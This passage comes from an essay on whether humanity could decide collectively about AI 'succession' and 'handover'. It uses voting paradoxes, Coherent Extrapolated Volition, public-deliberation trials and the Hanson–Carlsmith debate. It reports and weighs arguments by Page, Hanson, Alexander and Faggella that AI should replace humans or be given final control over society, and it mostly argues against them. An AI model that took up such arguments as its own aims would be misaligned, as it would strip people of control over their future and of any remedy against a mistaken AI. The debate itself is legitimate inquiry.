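- The group's ranking of A against B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.
- No one person's preferences always settle the result.

Majority voting between pairs of options fails the consistency condition. Take three futures: a halt to advanced AI (H), advanced AI under human control (C) and succession (S). Three groups of equal size rank them as follows.

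| Group | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | H | C | S |
| Eager for progress | C | S | H |
| Distrustful of human power | S | H | C |

The cautious group fears losing control. The eager group wants AI's cures and inventions, with the AI under human control if possible. The distrustful group would welcome a wise machine, but thinks the worst outcome is powerful AI controlled by a few humans. This view somewhat resembles Sutton's worry about central authorities.

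H beats C by two to one, with the votes of the cautious and distrustful groups. C beats S by the same margin, with the votes of the cautious and the eager. But S also beats H by two to one, because the eager and the distrustful prefer it. Majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and whichever option humanity chooses, two-thirds of people would prefer one of the others.

The result then depends on who sets the agenda. If people first choose between H and C, and the winner faces S, the result is succession. If they first choose between C and S, and the winner faces H, the result is a halt. If they first choose between S and H, and the winner faces C, the result is AI under human control. People have the same preferences and vote honestly in all three cases. Sutton's first step is that people have no consensus about how the world should be run. The difficulty here is deeper, because even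 complete knowledge of what everyone wants would not identify a common choice.

Arrow's theorem means only that no rule can prevent this for every possible set of rankings. The circle above depends on the distrustful group, the only one that ranks C last. If everyone saw C as the compromise between H and S, so that nobody ranked it last, majority voting could not go in a circle, as the economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s.

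### A shared refusal needs less agreement than a shared plan

A majority against succession would also break the circle. Suppose that 59% of people rank S last, a figure borrowed from Blue Rose only for illustration. 30% of all people rank the options H, C, S, and 29% rank them C, H, S. The remaining 41% all put S first. S then loses to both H and C by 59 to 41. An option must beat at least one other to be part of a circle, so S can't be in one, and a vote between H and C decides the outcome.

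Like the three people who shared only a last choice, the 59% could together rule out succession, even though they were split almost evenly between halting AI and developing it under human control. To agree on a plan, one camp would have had to persuade or outvote the other.

The voting rule still matters. If each person in this example voted only for their favourite future, S would win with 41%, against 30% for H and 29% for C, even though most people consider S the worst of the three. A referendum on the future of AI should let people rank the options, or ask about succession in a separate question.

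Americans do seem to agree more about what they don't want from AI than about what should be done. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of about 1,000 registered voters, about eight in ten wanted a careful approach to AI, but there was much less agreement on who should regulate it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

But the pollsters did not collect full rankings, so we don't know whether a majority ranks S last. A person who rejects a world run by superintelligent AI might dislike a permanent halt even more. Teslo reports that 45% of Blue Rose's respondents wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all, compared with the 59% who did not want to live in a world run by them. That suggests more people reject succession than reject the technology, but the 58% who would press the button suggest otherwise. Asking a few thousand people in each of several large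 countries to rank the three futures would be cheap, and more useful than another poll on whether AI is moving too fast.

Ranking outcomes also wouldn't settle which policy to choose, because people can't choose outcomes directly. An attempt at C might turn into S by accident, and people who all rank S last may disagree about whether a 1% or a 10% chance of that is worth taking. To act on their refusal of S, they would need to agree on how much risk to accept and who enforces the limit. That brings back some of the disagreement the refusal seemed to avoid, though it is still a smaller disagreement than one about how to run the world.

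### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Polls and votes record what people want now, which may rest on mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organization now called MIRI, proposed in 2004 that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. He called this Coherent Extrapolated Volition. In one of his examples, a man wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him the box he asked for would not get him what he wants. Yudkowsky's AI would apply the same reasoning to everyone's wishes about the future, and act only where the improved wishes cohere.

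People's views may not be compatible. More knowledge would remove disagreements that come from ignorance, but others may come from caring about different things. A person who values human self-government for its own sake and a person who cares only about the total happiness of all minds might both understand AI perfectly and still disagree about succession, perhaps more sharply than before.

Where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave the matter alone. He also wanted it to be easier for those wishes to stop something than to start it, so the AI would need much stronger agreement to take a positive step than to warn people off a mistake they would regret. This would seem to favour waiting on succession, since opposition from a large informed minority could be enough to prevent it.

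The provision works less well when doing nothing also has consequences. If companies are racing and people's extrapolated wishes don't agree on how to stop them, an AI that stays out of it lets the race determine the outcome. Using the proposal to settle the question of succession is also somewhat circular. Only an extremely capable AI could work out what eight billion people would want under better conditions, and people would have to accept its findings without being able to check them. That is very close to handover, in which people deliberately give an AI they trust the final say over society while they live on. Yudkowsky later said that nobody should try his proposal with the first powerful AI they build. The proposal also leaves open whose wishes should count.

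### How a procedure can give a group a will

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right, with judgments and goals that do not simply copy those of its members. A court or a company can hold a position, act on it and correct it when it conflicts with the group's other positions. An agreed procedure makes this possible, and the members need not have shared the resulting view beforehand.

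The argument starts from a puzzle about majority voting. A three-person panel, for example, might agree to permit succession only if it would be safe and people would live better under it.

| Member | Safe? | Better lives? | Permit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent. But a majority thinks succession would be safe, a majority thinks people would live better, and a majority opposes permitting it, so the panel's majority views contradict its own rule. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure meeting a few modest conditions, such as treating all members equally, can always avoid such contradictions.

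To be consistent, a group therefore has to let some of its judgments differ from the majority's. If the panel voted only on the two reasons and let the conclusion follow, it would permit succession, which two of its three members oppose. It could instead vote only on the conclusion and refuse, but then it could not give reasons for refusing that a majority accepted.

This weakens Sutton's first step, because a group can have a will without a shared outlook. Most countries pass laws without a consensus about how to live. But humanity has no such procedure for AI. The UN General Assembly can vote on a declaration, but it has little power to act on one or to keep its positions consistent over time. On List and Pettit's account, then, humanity could acquire a common will on succession but does not have one yet. The panel also shows why the choice of procedure would be so contentious, since two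 reasonable procedures, applied to the same three people's opinions, give opposite answers on whether to permit succession.

### Experiments in public deliberation

AI companies have run small trials of such procedures. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a chatbot's constitution, a list of principles that guide its training. Participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each.

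The software sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. The groups agreed on most statements but split on some, such as whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights. The organizers chose principles using a score that multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 90% support in one group and 30% in the other scores 0.27, while one with 60% in both scores 0.36. The rule therefore favors statements that both groups support, and it leaves out the questions that divide people most.

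About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and found the two models about equally capable in language and mathematics. Human raters judged them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories, such as disability. The exercise had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. Claude 3, released in 2024, adopted a principle from it about respecting disability rights.

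OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, then formed a team to build on their work. In 2025 it collected the views of more than 1,000 people from various countries on how its models should behave, and changed some of its published guidelines in response. Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator that drafts a statement for a group with divided opinions and revises it after criticism. In a study published in 2024, British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

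These trials show that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly and that a company can put some of their conclusions into practice. But the companies chose the questions, could ignore the answers, and asked mainly how AI should behave while it serves people. They do not appear to have asked participants about succession itself in any of the trials.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) used a questionnaire that briefed Americans on the debate before asking for their views. It told them that some experts fear highly autonomous AI "could become uncontrollable by humans", and that other experts disagree. But it presented the loss of control as a danger to regulate, not as a future people might choose or refuse. Blue Rose did ask about that future, but its respondents had not first heard the case for succession or debated it with anyone. Nobody knows whether the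 59% would be higher or lower if they had.

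## Whether living humans have the right to decide

According to several accounts, the Google co-founder Larry Page once called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for wanting to protect humans from intelligent machines. In Tegmark's account in *Life 3.0*, Page said that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of treating some forms of life as inferior merely because they were made of silicon. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013 and The New York Times to 2015, and Page doesn't seem to have given his own version in public. If Page was right, a human vote against succession would resemble a vote by one race to keep power over another, and it might have no authority even if humanity had a common will and could carry it out.

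Musk now sounds less opposed. In August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and loads the main software, and it has little use after that.) In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus and OpenAI's Dean Ball both took him to mean that machines should replace people. Musk didn't say what would happen to people afterwards.

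### Whether AIs are descendants

The idea that machines could be humanity's offspring dates back at least to 1987, when the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote of machines that would call themselves "our descendants" (cited in Wright, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*). The economist Robin Hanson applies this idea to the question of who may decide, arguing in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that people must free their artificial descendants to choose what they will become.

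Hanson (2023) argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that human cultures vary enormously and have changed about as fast as technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concludes that people's descendants will soon have very different values, with or without AI, and that some people alive today may live to see those descendants hold more power than they do. He asks whether it can matter so much that some descendants come from "metal and math" and others from sex and parenting.

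In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) makes a similar reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a book that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He paraphrases them as saying that if you know only that a mind came from natural selection or from training on data, you can predict little about what it will want in new circumstances. Hanson replies that natural selection produced human minds too, so the premise also gives some reason to worry about human descendants.

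Hanson argues that earlier generations gave way to successors they had never approved. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood them, and he credits progress partly to widespread ignorance of the future. He fears that if the world votes to stop AI, it will also vote to stop the next big change, and so on until progress "grinds to a halt". He has been wary of the global control needed to prevent unapproved descendants since at least 2012, when he described, in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, how older generations dislike the values of younger, more powerful ones.

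Hanson's own examples complicate the claim that nobody ever had a veto. He says that fifty years ago the public vividly pictured a nuclear-powered future and basically voted no, and that something similar has happened with the genetic engineering of humans. Some generations have therefore had a veto and used it. Hanson thinks these refusals did a lot of harm, and he may well be right about nuclear power, but a right to decide includes a right to decide badly. Lacking the power to decide also doesn't show that people lack the right, since the subjects of absolute monarchs had no vote either. Hanson is also less firm on this than he sounds. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay that Panickssery (2023) excerpts, he allows that a central power permitting only widely approved changes may be "a proposal worth considering", though he doesn't think AI is the fundamental problem.

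### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answered Hanson in a 2024 series of essays, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He concedes that what a mind is made of shouldn't matter morally, and he worries that humanity will treat digital minds horribly. He also admits he is somewhat uncomfortable with controlling the values of future people, even if their values would otherwise drift towards something he found worthless.

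But Carlsmith denies that fear of a different kind of mind is always prejudice. If Bob likes murder and is about to gain power, his neighbours are right to fear him. Hanson expects companies to train AIs to fit into the human economy, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson concludes too quickly from this that AIs will have values like ours. Hanson also relies partly on law and social pressure to protect people. These work while humans control the courts and armies, but it is much less clear that they would work once AIs held most of the hard power.

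Hanson often asks whether people today are glad that the ancient Greeks did not force Greek values on the future. Carlsmith replies that of course they are, but that almost any being is glad that the process that created it did not create someone with other values instead. Beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be glad too. He thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad that they did not force their values on the future. If a good argument would have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

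Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reason has driven most changes in values. On his view, the Greeks might have heard every argument and still found the modern world horrifying, which makes it hard to see why they should have welcomed it, or why people now should welcome a future that would horrify them. I think Carlsmith has the better argument here, but his test doesn't entitle living people to make their values permanent, because they may be making mistakes as serious as Aristotle's.

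Hanson also compares full alignment to enslavement. Carlsmith answers with a thought experiment in which a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. Someone who diverts the boulder to a button that creates Bill instead has not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith admits that current AI training isn't much like this. Developers reshape a system that already exists, which comes closer to what Hanson objects to.

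### Handover and consent

In a handover, people would choose to give up the final say, whereas Hanson's descendants would take over without anyone's permission. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the idea of a handover in October 2026. He treats the state as a service provider, to be judged by whether it helps individuals achieve their goals and not by which species runs it. In the boldest version, people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned and then ask it, in words quoted by Teslo, to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

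Alexander doesn't want to rush, and supports a plan called AI 2040 that would first give scientists time to solve alignment. But he thinks banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn humanity to "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave", as Torres quotes him. His argument is strong in the case of people whose human governments jail or starve them, since they already have little say.

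Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover to an AI, or when most of humanity would have consented to the handover. She also finds it unclear how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. Even if it was, she argues, people would live comfortably in a civilization whose direction they no longer chose.

The comparison with a service provider seems to fail because people who handed power to an AI could not dismiss it. Customers can leave a bad provider, and voters can remove a government, but if people could still overrule the AI, they would not have handed over the final say. They would therefore be relying on a single judgment about a mind far beyond their understanding. Alexander could reply that a benevolent AI would return power to people who wanted it back. Perhaps it would, but if they were wrong to think it benevolent, they would have no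 remedy.

Some people also value governing themselves regardless of the results. In the Gold Coast, now Ghana, the independence leader Kwame Nkrumah ran a newspaper with the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity." A defender of handover can fairly reply that colonial rulers served their own interests and an aligned AI would not. But Nkrumah wanted independence even if it meant giving up tranquillity, so a ruler who served the colony's people better would not have met his objection.

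In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) writes, "I do not consent", and argues that no person or group has a single will to hand over. Zhou sees every person, group and AI as a coalition of wills competing for control, and thinks a permanent settlement among them would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. This argument starts close to Sutton's claim that humanity has no unified point of view, but it leads to almost the opposite conclusion. If nobody can speak for humanity, nobody can give away its power. That is a serious problem even for a handover with majority support, because the people who voted for it would permanently give up other people's say as well as their own.

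*Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, gives a religious reason to limit what a majority may decide. The departments hold that people have dignity because God created them in his image, not because of their intelligence or any other ability. On this view, a machine would not gain a claim to rule by being more intelligent, and no vote could take away a person's dignity. Someone who doesn't share the theology can reject the premise, though many secular defenders of human rights also hold that there are some things a majority may not decide.

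### Whether there is an alternative to handover

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks most AI leaders know that people don't want handover, but that these leaders have no better plan. Boaz Barak, for instance, wants people to stay in control by monitoring AIs and using aligned ones to hold back the others. Mowshowitz points out that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. Mowshowitz thinks the other alternatives, except for not building superintelligence, are either worse than handover or too unstable to last.

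If Mowshowitz is right, superintelligence under lasting human control is not a real option, and people must choose between a halt and succession. This would make voting simpler, because majority preferences can't form a cycle when there are only two options. But it would leave many people without their first choice. Mowshowitz has shown only that he knows of no workable middle course, not that none exists. Limits of the kind OpenAI proposes could give people time to look for one, if governments enforced them.

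Amodei disavowed handover on 25 November, writing that efficiency and security are never worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Mowshowitz finds this consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, but Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from them that Amodei supports handover. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, whereas most Americans in the Blue Rose poll did not want to live under AI rule.

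### Who would get a vote

If people agreed to settle succession by a vote, they would first have to decide who could take part. They couldn't settle that by voting, because that vote would need a list of voters too. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people". Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

The choice of boundary can determine the result. In the 1918 general election, most Irish constituencies elected candidates who wanted independence, while most of those in what became Northern Ireland elected unionists. Each side could claim a majority among the people it thought entitled to decide.

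A common answer is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. For succession, that includes every living person, which is a strong reason not to leave the decision to a few companies or to the US and Chinese governments. But it also includes people who don't exist yet, and they may greatly outnumber the living.

Future people can't vote, and who they will be depends on the decision. A halt might lead to humans who are mostly glad of the halt, and succession to AIs who are mostly glad of succession, so consulting them wouldn't settle the question even if it were possible. Living people can at best act as trustees, and trustees who don't know what their beneficiaries will want have good reason to keep options open. A temporary halt does this better than an irreversible handover, and a ban that later generations could never lift wouldn't do it at all.

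Some of those affected might be AIs. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss minds that run on computers and have their own interests. Nobody knows whether today's AIs have interests. If some future AIs did, their owners could copy them in vast numbers. If one AI were copied so that the total doubled every day, the copies would outnumber the world's 8.3 billion people after 33 days, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. If each mind had one vote, whoever could pay for the most computers would decide the outcome.

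Denying every AI a vote would prevent this, but Page could then repeat his charge of speciesism. People could instead give each family of copies one vote, or limit copying before letting AIs vote. They might also protect AIs' interests without letting them vote, as they do with children. Another problem is that companies train AIs' preferences, so a company could produce millions of voters who sincerely wanted what the company wanted.

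Shulman and Bostrom also consider how to divide resources. Digital minds might turn resources into wellbeing so efficiently that someone who cared only about total wellbeing would give them everything. But giving them 99.99% and humans 0.01% would be almost as good by that standard, and if AI had made the world rich enough, humans could still be far better off than they are now. This division of wealth is attractive, but it leaves open who has the final say, so it would probably satisfy Alexander more than Teslo.

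Restricting the vote to humans would require defining who counts as human. Torres argues that the debate about AI successionism distracts from another way of ending the species, in which people merge with machines or continue as software by uploading their minds. These posthumans might see themselves as humanity's continuation. But Torres thinks it implausible that they would keep sharing resources with biological humans who had become useless to them, so coexistence would end in replacement. That seems too confident, because the 0.01% bargain suggests that keeping humans could take very few resources. Still, biological humans would depend on the posthumans' willingness to provide those resources.

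Uploading would also bring the copying problem into a humans-only electorate. If uploaded people counted as human, they could copy themselves and multiply their votes. If they didn't count, people would lose their vote by uploading, even if they remembered their whole lives and felt like the same person. Sutton includes augmented humans among the successors, which raises a milder form of the same problem.

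These puzzles are mostly about whom to add to the electorate. They give little reason to exclude people alive now, and even less reason to let a few companies decide for everyone.

### Wanting a successor and wanting a choice

A person can welcome succession and still think humanity should decide on it together. Daniel Faggella believes humanity should create a "worthy successor", and the podcast he hosts, The Trajectory, has a series on posthuman intelligences that would "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Shapiro (2026), who once held this kind of view and now rejects it, summarizes Faggella in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* as saying that people have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside.

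Faggella and Sutton both favor AI succession but disagree about whether people should govern it collectively. Faggella has called for international governance of advanced AI because he thinks a race between companies and states could easily produce an unworthy successor. Sutton opposes central control and regards the demand to keep humans in charge as a kind of entitlement.

Faggella's position still requires somebody to judge which successor is worthy. He looks for consciousness and an ability to keep developing new powers, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine. Even people who accept his criteria could disagree about whether a particular AI meets them, and a mistake could leave the future to a machine that felt nothing.
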